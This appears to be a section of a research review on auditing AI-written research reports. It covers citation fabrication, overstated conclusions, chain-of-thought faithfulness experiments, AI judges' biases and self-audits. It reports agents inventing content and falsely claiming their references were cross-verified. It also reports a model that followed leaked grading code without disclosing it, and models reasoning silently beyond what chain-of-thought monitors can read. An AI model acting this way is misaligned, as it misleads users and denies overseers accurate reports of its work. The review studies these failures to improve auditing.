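The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, classified failures in about 1,000 reports. Its benchmark, FINDER, contains 100 detailed research tasks and 419 checklist items. Five language models proposed failure categories, which human experts helped refine into 14.

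| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Invented content that looks scholarly | 19.0% |
| Too little outside information gathered | 16.3% |
| Shallow analysis | 11.1% |
| Wrong style or format | 10.7% |
| Misunderstood request | 10.6% |
| Failure to verify sources | 8.7% |
| Eight other categories | 23.7% |

These are shares of failures, not of reports. If each report had two failures, with at most one from the top category, 38 per cent of reports would contain invented content. The OPPO team calls that category "strategic content fabrication", but the reports can show only that the content was unfounded, not that it was strategic.

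One task asked for original research papers on AI in psychotherapy and excluded reviews. The system listed 24 references and stated that "all references have been cross-verified and meet the specified requirements". Several links did not open or pointed to database entries that don't exist, and at least one reference was a review or commentary. A reader can refute the system's claim without a run log, which is unusual for a claim about process. The review or commentary never met the requirements, so the system either did not check it or checked it badly. A dead link alone would not be enough to refute the claim, since a page can disappear after someone checks it.

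Two other cases show how a report can look methodical without being so. Perplexity's agent planned 11 chapters on corrosion inhibitors that would draw partly on statistics from research databases. When it could not access the databases, it kept the plan and filled the chapters with content of its own. Like Dimyanoglu's agents, it finished the report without the evidence that its method required. Google's agent estimated the Chinese market for a metro train part and cited a real, relevant 2023 paper about wear on that part in Guangzhou's metro. But it took the replacement rate in its calculation from a 2017 report on high-speed trains, so the metro paper had no effect on that figure.

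### Results for newer models

Models released in 2026 still overstate what their sources show. For example, a report might cite sources that describe a smuggling method at one port and conclude that smugglers use it across the region. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the main conclusions of reports. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting passages from the report's sources, and another collected passages that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the overstatement from 1 to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as material. The ranges below cover four sets of questions.

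| System | Conclusions materially stronger than the sources |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues think such limited reading contributes to overstatement, yet Luna was one of the two best systems in the test. It may have avoided overstatement by making modest claims from search extracts. A statement in such a system's report that it had read all its sources would still be false, however cautious the report's conclusions were.

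*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored reports by still newer systems. For evidence, ChatGPT's deep research agent with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Kimi K3's 77, Claude Opus 5's 70 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 46. These are quality scores, so 86 does not mean that sources supported 86 per cent of the claims. They are also uncertain, because when people and the AI judge compared 80 pairs of reports, they agreed on which had better evidence, or that the two were equal, in only 59 per cent of cases. Agreement was higher on the other four qualities they compared.

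### Why the rates differ

GPT-5.4's results show how much the definition matters. In *Cited but Not Verified*, its sources supported 48 per cent of its claims. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which required models to back clinical claims with quotations, over 98 per cent of its claims came with a quotation that passed a word-for-word check. The two figures measure different things, because an exact quotation can still fail to support the claim beside it. Requiring quotations may also have improved the model's work, but comparing these two studies cannot show whether it did.

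One study can produce several citation rates for the same system, and a company could truthfully advertise any of them. Hirsch and colleagues measured AI-Q's citation recall at 59 per cent on their original 20 tasks and 65 per cent on a larger set of 50. Its citation precision, which is calculated from the citations it gave, was 88 per cent.

The AI judge adds its own errors. The judge in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* gave the same label as human annotators for 76 per cent of sentences, and the one in *DeepTRACE* had a correlation of 0.62 with people's decisions about support. Suppose that 80 per cent of a report's citations are sound, and a judge wrongly rejects a fifth of the sound ones and accepts a tenth of the bad ones. It will report a rate of

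$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 66\%.$$

A more lenient judge could report over 80 per cent for the same citations.

Some differences between studies may be mistakes. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put the citation accuracy of Perplexity's deep research agent at 58 per cent, while the OPPO team put it at 5 per cent. The second study used harder tasks, but it also reports an average of 29 supported citations per report. At 5 per cent accuracy, a typical report would need roughly 560 citations to reach that number, whereas the first study found that the agent listed about eight sources per answer.

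## Whether a model's stated reasoning shows that it checked for bias

An AI system that leaned towards one answer from the start could still write "we checked for confirmation bias and found none", because the lean would probably affect the check too. In the British police case, inspectors inferred confirmation bias from the direction of the errors, not from officers' accounts of their own thinking.

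Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that used chain of thought in a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model. An auditor might likewise accept a passage in which the model considers its biases and dismisses them. Experiments show how far such a passage can be trusted.

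### The biasing-cue experiment

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that the user favours B. If the answer changes to B, the cue probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the cue or argues for B as if the cue had played no part.

Suppose the researcher does this with 200 questions, each with four options, and 60 answers move to the cued option. Models also change some answers when nothing has changed in the question. If 20 other answers move to the two remaining options, 10 to each, then about 10 of the 60 would probably have moved to the cued option anyway. The cue accounts for the other 50. If the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 15 cases, the disclosure rate is

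$$\frac{15}{60} = 25\% \qquad \text{or, after the correction,} \qquad \frac{15}{50} = 30\%.$$

With a rate that low, an auditor learns very little from reasoning that doesn't mention a cue. Imagine 100 reports, of which the requester's opinion swayed 30. If the reasoning admits this in a quarter of the 30, it is silent for 22.5 swayed reports, on average, and for all 70 of the others. The chance that the opinion swayed a report with silent reasoning is then

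$$\frac{22.5}{22.5 + 70} \approx 24\%,$$

compared with 30 per cent before the auditor read anything. With a disclosure rate of 90 per cent, it would fall to 4 per cent.

### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2023. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that disputes some of the conclusions drawn from it, they compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it, so the stated reasoning could not have fully determined the answers.

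In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model's answer was already fixed before it wrote its reasoning. They gave a large Anthropic model eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer was the same wherever they cut, the missing sentences had not affected it.

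In another experiment, researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. One problem stated that 30 per cent of a population owned a television and that 24 per cent of those owners had at least four, which makes 7.2 per cent of the population. When the altered reasoning used 20 per cent instead of 24, the model calculated 6 per cent and chose a wrong option, so it was evidently using the written reasoning to reach its answer.

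The table gives five of the eight tests. The dependence scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that cutting or altering the reasoning changed the answer more often.

| Test | Dependence, reasoning cut short | Dependence, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
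| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time in algebra and less than 10 per cent of the time on the three school science tests. But dependence on reasoning falls almost steadily as accuracy without reasoning rises, so a low score may mainly show that the questions were easy. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which examines the measure on other model families, raises this concern in its title. On the logic test, the model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning, yet the reasoning hardly improved them.

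Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasons written after the answer can still be true. A model could reach its conclusion first and then describe the evidence for it accurately. But if the conclusion was already fixed when the model wrote its paragraph about bias, that paragraph did not make the conclusion any less biased.

### Cues that reasoning models leave out

In 2025, Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of cues 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The rates fell to 20 and 29 per cent for potentially harmful prompts. Disclosure also fell as the questions became more complex, which is a concern for applying the results to intelligence analysis.

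The study used six cues:

- the user's opinion of the answer
- an earlier answer attributed to the model
- a black square beside the chosen option in ten worked examples
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- leaked grading code
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

Anthropic later said the test no longer worked because its newer models had largely stopped using such cues. But in 2026, a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the test on 30 models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, the project's write-up, reports that every model still followed some incorrect cues, though newer Claude models did so less often than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed incorrect cues most, and they rarely mentioned the cues.

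All 30 models disclosed a cue less often when it was correct than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes corrected their own mistakes when asked again, without help from the cue. Removing questions that the models could sometimes answer unaided cut the gap to 19 points. If a requester shares a correct hunch, the system may therefore repeat it without disclosing the hunch's influence, and the requester may mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

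One of the project's transcripts shows how much a finished answer can omit. DeepSeek-R1 was asked about an 87-year-old woman who understood her condition and refused insulin. It also saw leaked grading code that marked "seek a court order to appoint a legal guardian" as correct. In its chain of thought, the model argued repeatedly that doctors should offer insulin and let her refuse. It noted that the code marked the guardian answer as correct, considered going along with that "for the sake of the exercise", and returned to its own view. Its visible response recommended seeking a guardian, citing the patient's isolation and the hospital's liability, and didn't mention the code.

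The response appears to weigh four options and give reasons for choosing one, but only the chain of thought mentions the code. Two AI judges disagreed about whether that chain of thought was faithful. Claude Opus 4.8 counted it as faithful because it mentioned the code and the answer depended on the code, while Claude 3 Opus decided that the model had argued against using the code. Across DeepSeek-R1's transcripts, Claude 3 Opus found much less disclosure than Claude Opus 4.8, and the project could not establish which judge was right. Published disclosure rates therefore depend partly on who judges the reasoning.

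### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these experiments set the wrong standard by treating every unmentioned cue as proof of unfaithful reasoning, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. A short account can omit an influence and still be accurate about the rest.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, offers a more practical defence by treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything, but if it has to solve a puzzle to find the answer, it will probably need to write down some of the steps.

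METR tested whether Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B reveal in their written reasoning that they used a clue. It chose mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and supplied a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, so a correct answer meant that it had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were plain, and others were hidden in sums or brainteasers. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those were doubtful.

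For this result, METR used a looser standard of faithfulness than Anthropic did. Under METR's rule, a model that worked through the clue's arithmetic but claimed to have seen the sum in a dream would pass, because its steps are visible. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use clues at all, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

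METR then had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the first model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. Even at that accuracy, many of the flagged runs would be false alarms if clue use were rare. Among 1,000 runs of which 50 used a clue, the second model would flag about 50 correctly and 36 wrongly.

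### Why bias is harder to see than a hidden calculation

A model can lean towards someone's opinion without calculating anything. METR found that the plain clues it copied from Anthropic, including an expert's opinion, were trivial for every model it tested. Its detector still caught about 99 per cent of the runs with the simplest clues, probably because the problems were too hard for the models to solve without the clues, so a correct answer with no valid derivation was easy to spot. In intelligence analysis, by contrast, a competent writer can often make a respectable case for several conclusions, so a biased report may contain a good argument.

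*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how a model makes many small choices as it reasons, and how hidden information can nudge those choices while each step still sounds plausible. When this happens, an auditor looking for logical holes will find little. In the example of the ship that went silent, halving one probability reversed the conclusion, and either figure could pass as an honest estimate.

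The same essay argues that this kind of nudging would not let a model carry out a complex hidden plan, so monitoring the chain of thought remains useful for safety. That argument is reasonable for sabotage but much less reassuring for an auditor of intelligence reports, because a series of small nudges is enough to bias a report.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about why a model gave an answer from questions about the steps it took. The statement "We checked for confirmation bias and found none" makes claims about both. The chain of thought may well show that the model listed and discussed contrary evidence, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing irrelevant influenced the conclusion.

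### How much reasoning is still visible

METR's defence covers tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there are fewer of these than in 2025. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

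凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and a mathematics problem is not an intelligence assessment. But a model that can do this much silently could also weigh a few reports about a ship without writing down how.

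In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI link the ability to reason without writing to better pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and to some changes in model design. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, but say their measures are imperfect. Written reasoning is still useful, since *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading it worked better than watching a model's actions alone, and that longer chains of thought were usually more informative.

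Outsiders often can't read a model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what companies disclosed as of May 2026. OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning and reported its length. Anthropic offered summaries written by a model and, for some of its newest models, omitted the reasoning by default. An auditor may therefore be reading one model's summary of another model's stated reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the requester's opinion, either model may have left it out. The low disclosure rates for GPT-5.6 in the Redwood project have the same weakness, because they also came from summaries.

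### Leaning towards the requester's view

The most obvious cue in a request for a report is what the requester already believes. Recent evidence on this is mixed. In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, an incorrect opinion stated by the user had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to exam questions. Leaked grading code changed far more of its answers than any other cue, and a black square changed 24 per cent of them.

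But exam questions have a right answer, and the model often knows it. Almost all of the 30 models followed incorrect cues more often on a test of difficult science questions than on a general exam, perhaps because they were less sure of their answers. Most questions in intelligence analysis are similarly uncertain. The DeepTRACE experiments found that GPT-5's deep research agent could argue either side of a debate depending on how the user framed it.

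Requesters also reveal their views in less obvious ways than "I think the answer is B". A request to "assess the ship's role in the smuggling network" assumes that the ship had one. Moore's researcher profile, the list of his own biases, also shows his agent what he would like to hear. The profile may help or harm the analysis, and the reader can't tell which from the agent's statement that it took the profile into account. Moore could find out by running the same claims with his profile, with its opposite and with none.

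### Applying the experiment to a report

An auditor with access to the system can change its input and see whether the conclusion changes, without relying on what the system writes about its own reasoning. The studies above mostly used short questions with known answers. A report has no answer key, so the auditor has to decide beforehand how each change should affect the conclusion.

| Change | What should happen | Sign of a problem |
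|---|---|---|
| Reverse the requester's stated view | The conclusion stays the same | It follows the requester |
| Present the same evidence in a different order | The conclusion stays the same | It follows whatever came first or last |
| Remove the source the report relies on most | The conclusion moves as far as the report's own analysis implies | It stays where it was |

For the ship, the auditor could write two otherwise identical requests, one saying "we believe this was a secret transfer" and the other "we believe the transmitter broke". The requester should give no reasons and claim no special knowledge, because an experienced port inspector's view, for example, is itself some evidence, and a sensible analyst might move towards it.

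Suppose the system favours a secret transfer in 8 of 10 runs with the first request and 3 of 10 with the second. If the requester's view had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 7 per cent of the time. With 16 of 20 and 6 of 20, it would occur about 0.4 per cent of the time. The auditor should also compare the stated probabilities, because bias may raise "roughly even chance" to "likely" without changing which explanation comes first.

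If the conclusion changes with the requester's view, the auditor can check whether the bias enters during the search or the writing. An agent told to expect smuggling may search for evidence of smuggling and find it. To test for this, the auditor can collect the evidence once, using a neutral request, and give that same evidence to the writing step with each version of the requester's view. If the conclusions no longer differ, the view was probably affecting the search and not the writing.

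The order of the evidence also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that agents adopted a false document's conclusion about twice as often when they received it just before writing as when they received it at the start. An auditor can test for this by putting the satellite images first in some runs and last in others. This also comes close to testing for confirmation bias as Heuer understood it, because a system that settles on the first plausible answer will tend to follow the evidence it sees first.

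In the ship's matrix, removing the satellite images lowers the probability of a secret transfer from 53 to 16 per cent. A system that still reports a roughly even chance without the images was not relying on them as its matrix implies. It may have been relying on the requester's view, on something it learned in training, or on another source that repeats the satellite company's finding, so the auditor has to remove any such source along with the images.

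These changes won't expose a bias that affects every version equally. If the model learned in training to associate the ship's flag with smuggling, it may favour a secret transfer as the explanation, whatever the requester believes and however the auditor arranges the evidence. The auditor can test for this by changing the flag in the documents, if the flag has no bearing on the answer.

An auditor can adapt Lanham and colleagues' method of inserting mistakes to test a system that writes a matrix before its conclusion. The auditor edits the matrix and asks the system to write only the conclusion. For example, halving the chance of seeing the satellite images after a secret transfer should make a broken transmitter the more likely explanation. If the system objects to the change, it is at least reading the matrix. If it repeats its original conclusion without comment in run after run, the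 matrix had little influence on that conclusion.

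## Human raters, AI judges and self-audits as checkers

Most readers of an AI report cannot rerun the system that wrote it, so they have to rely on someone else's check. The checker may be a person with a scoring guide, a second language model or the system itself.

### Scoring reports against the tradecraft standards

The US office that evaluates finished intelligence products uses a detailed scoring guide based on Directive 203. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested whether different people using the guide reach the same scores. They recruited 15 raters who all had experience marking essays and had, or were working towards, research degrees in the humanities. The raters trained for two hours, discussing sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the guide. They then worked alone for four days, scoring 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems.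 Each problem came with all the information needed to solve it.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than from the raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Number of raters averaged | Reliability of the score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
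| 15 | 0.90 |

The researchers counted a value below 0.40 as poor, 0.60 as good and 0.75 as excellent. They therefore recommend at least three raters per report. However, the 95 per cent interval for three raters runs from 0.42 to 0.80, so some groups of three did much worse than the average.

Averaging helps because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater's reliability is $r$, the reliability of an average over $n$ raters is about

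$$R_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.366$, the predicted reliability of six raters' average score is 0.78, close to the measured value, and reaching 0.90 takes about 16 raters. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the raters share, so if they all reward the same superficial feature, adding raters only makes the wrong score more consistent.

The raters thought the guide did encourage this. One complained that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Others noticed that a report could score highly without answering the question, and that reports lost more marks for explaining a probability badly than for not explaining it at all. These weaknesses matter more for AI reports than for the human ones in the experiment, because a language model can add headings to any draft in seconds.

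Even on the criterion for accurate judgments, raters only marked judgments as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", so a clear and unconditional judgment could earn full marks and still be wrong. Marcoci and colleagues did not test whether high-scoring reports reached correct conclusions. They also did not test experienced government assessors, who might agree more with each other but would face messier reports.

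### The CIA's retraction of 19 products

On 20 February 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products. According to the agency's announcement, *DCIA Retracts Biased Intelligence Products to Reinforce CIA Analytic Objectivity* (CIA, 2026), they did not meet tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had picked them from hundreds published over the past decade. An internal review led by Michael Ellis, the deputy director, agreed with the board.

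The CIA released redacted versions of three of the retracted reports. They covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020), and women's role in recruiting for violent white extremist groups (2021). Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the retractions. CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026) quotes him as saying he had sent such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence".

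Critics objected to who had judged the analyses. Senator Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, argued in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that intelligence professionals should make these judgments and that a politically appointed board appeared to be dictating what analysis was acceptable. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* warned that the retractions could teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable.

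Others defended the reports themselves. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, cites former officials who read the three released reports and found no bias or poor tradecraft. They thought the reports reflected the priorities of earlier administrations. That is not in itself a fault, because Directive 203 requires analysis to be relevant to its customers. Stabile also argues that later events support the 2021 report, which described women taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a US court sentenced Dallas Humber, who had played such a role in the Terrorgram Collective, to 30 years in prison. Her case supports the report's conclusion, but a report can reach a correct conclusion and still have poor sourcing or slanted wording.

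The announcement doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't link any product to a particular standard or passage. It also omits scores and the number of people who read each product. That number matters when reviewers pick the worst few from a large pile. If one rater in Marcoci and colleagues' experiment had placed a report two standard deviations below average, a second rater would have placed it only about 0.7 below, on average. The internal review was a second reading, but it apparently began with products the board had already flagged. A fairer test would mix the 19 with similar products the board had accepted and give them all to several raters who did not know which were which.

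### Experts who check single claims

Experts working alone also do badly at checking individual claims, even though this sounds easier than scoring a whole report. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others, including real sentences altered to contain a factual error. The experts knew that hidden tests affected their pay, but they judged only 60.8 per cent of the test claims correctly.

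Four fifths of the test claims were unsupported, so rejecting every claim would have scored 80 per cent. The experts' overall score doesn't show how their mistakes were split between supported and unsupported claims, but it implies that they accepted between 24 and 49 per cent of the unsupported ones. The figure would be 24 per cent if they wrongly rejected every supported claim and 49 per cent if they rejected none.

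The experts did much better when they reviewed evidence gathered by AI agents. The agents checked the same claims and had to give reasons and sources whenever they disagreed with the current verdict. An expert then decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9 per cent. The agents became more capable over those rounds, so the gain does not come from the reviewing procedure alone. The result still suggests that a human checker should receive the evidence for and against a claim, not just the claim.

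### AI judges and citations

The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and, according to Government Executive, compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. If the same model does both, it will be checking its own work. The US Air Force treats the reliability of such checks as an open problem. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an intelligence staff asks researchers how to verify that a model complies with Directive 203.

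More evidence exists on the narrower task of judging whether a source supports a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* compared an AI judge with two people on clinical claims that came with exact quotations. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested several judges on claims made by AI search systems. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied reports on computer science. *GANDR* (2026) tested a checker for legal answers against two annotators with legal training.

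| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Whether a quotation supports a claim fully, partly or not at all | 89–91% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Whether a claim has support | 80–90% with one annotator, higher with the other |
| Hwang and colleagues | Whether citations fully support a claim | 69% |
| *GANDR* | Which of four verdicts fits a legal claim | 46% |

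Much of this range comes from differences between the tasks. A judge given one exact quotation has little to search through, while the legal checker had to choose among four verdicts. The checker often agreed with the annotators that a claim lacked proper support but chose a different label. When it labelled a claim "miscited", the annotators agreed in only 15 of 35 cases. Even a small model can do well when the categories are clear. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini sorted citation failures with kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority view of three people.

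As with source grades, some of the disagreement with AI judges arises because people also disagree with each other. The two people in *Verifiable by Construction* agreed with each other on 91 per cent of the quotations, about as often as they agreed with the judge. Hwang and colleagues also asked experts which of two reports was better, allowing ties. The experts gave the same answer 55 per cent of the time, and the AI judge matched them 52 per cent of the time. That judge was better at ranking systems by their average quality than at comparing individual reports, so a good record in ranking systems is weak evidence that its verdict on one report is right.

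AI judges also err in different directions. Hwang and colleagues' judge was usually more lenient than people, while the judge in *Verifiable by Construction* was stricter in every disagreement with either annotator. In the multimodal study, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, and Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient. An auditor therefore has to compare the judge they are using with human raters on a sample before correcting its results.

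### Authority, style and a judge's own writing

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that an AI judge might score a telecoms answer with invented references to technical standards above a correct answer with no references. This authority bias is an obvious danger when reports include source grades and tradecraft language. *BiasScope* (2026) lists another relevant bias, in which a judge sees that the conclusion is right and overlooks fallacies in the reasoning. A judge that agrees with the winning hypothesis could therefore approve a defective matrix.

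Even a one-word label can change an AI judge's verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached arbitrary labels to pairs of answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the answers. Both models favoured answers labelled "expert" over those labelled "human", and ranked answers labelled as a language model's or of unknown origin below both. They also preferred "new" answers to "old" ones. Like the models in the biasing-cue experiments, the judges did not properly acknowledge these influences.

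A legal exam provides a more natural test of style against substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded exam papers that language models had written for a Polish legal qualification. It was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o and the official committee gave similar marks for style and language, but GPT-4o marked the legal content far more generously and missed many of the weaknesses the committee found. It gave 90 points to Claude's paper and 85 to one by Bielik, a Polish model, although Bielik's was much worse, according to the study. Newer models may know enough law to catch more of the errors.

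Auditors can test a judge for authority bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a method in which a model adds one or two invented citations and academic jargon to a wrong answer without changing its claim. The model also rewrites the correct answer in a casual, hedged style. If the judge then switches to the wrong answer, it is reacting to presentation. Changing only one answer at a time helps an auditor tell whether the switch came from the added citations and jargon or from the casual, hedged style. Directive 203 requires analysts to express uncertainty, so a judge that penalises hedging would mark down reports for following the directive.

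Models also tend to favour their own writing, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises research that found this bias in many popular models and on several kinds of task. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text, and it grew when a model repeatedly refined its own work. A system that revises a report until its own checker approves it could therefore make the report more fluent and closer to what the system favours without making it more accurate.

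Removing the writer's name from a report only partly reduces bias in an AI judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) links bias to labels that tell a judge whether a text is its own, and an auditor can easily delete those labels. The writing style is still recognisable, so it is safer to use a judge from a different model family.

### When a system checks its own work

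In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that work through a computer's command line tried to verify their solutions 99.5 per cent of the time. About 93 per cent of the errors their checks flagged were real. But many wrong solutions passed the checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

A self-audit that reports a problem is thus much more informative than one that finds none. Suppose 30 of 100 reports contain a serious error, and self-audits flag 12 of those and 2 sound ones. Of the 14 flagged reports, 12 contain a serious error. But so do 18 of the 86 that pass, so passing the audit lowers the chance of a serious error only from 30 to 21 per cent. The clean self-audits in Moore's archive deserve similarly little weight.

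Obvious errors are easier to catch than plausible ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error in 91 per cent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent. A wrong departure date for a ship is an example of a plausible wrong value.

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't apply what it knows. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. One of the simplest was that 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui defined the blind spot as

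$$1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own answer}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}.$$

If a model corrects 80 per cent of the errors in users' messages but only 28 per cent of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot is 65 per cent. The average across 14 open models was 64.5 per cent. These models lacked the training in long reasoning that many newer models have, and Tsui found far more examples of self-correction in the data for such training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent on average, so the models often had the knowledge needed to correct their errors.

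Having a model review the finished text in a new session may not help much by itself. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this approach, citing research in which models that tried to correct themselves without outside feedback sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. But Tsui also tested models on mistakes they had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent. They may not have known the right answers to the rest, and a new session with no new information cannot supply them.

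Access to sources helps more, especially when the checker asks specific questions. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) compared three versions of a checker for a web research agent's answers. The version that could not look anything up was right every time it rejected an answer, but it caught mainly obvious failures and accepted many incorrect answers. The version that could consult sources but did not break the job into smaller questions tended to redo the whole task and repeat the agent's mistakes. The full checker asked narrow questions about likely weak points, such as whether a claim depended on a secondary source. It scored 12 to 48 per cent higher than the other two on a combined measure of how many errors it caught and how often its rejections were correct.

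DeepFact's own checking agent works similarly. It uses the entire report as context, searches for documents beyond those the report cites, and generates follow-up questions about details. Huang and colleagues found it 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an older automated fact-checker. The comparison may overstate their agent's advantage, because agents of this kind had proposed some of the benchmark's answers. A separate checker can also be misled by the same bad source as the writer, as the second agent often was in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with false documents.

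### How readers respond to citations and statements of method

Readers seldom check citations, but they trust an answer more when it has them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Each participant saw no citations, one or five. The cited web pages were relevant for some people, while others saw random pages taken from earlier participants' questions. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

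Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8 per cent. A "check" meant moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address, so participants probably read sources for even fewer answers. Checking seemed to give people some protection against random citations, because they trusted answers whose random citations they had checked about as much as answers with no citations. But participants were not randomly assigned to check, and those who were already suspicious may have been more likely to do so.

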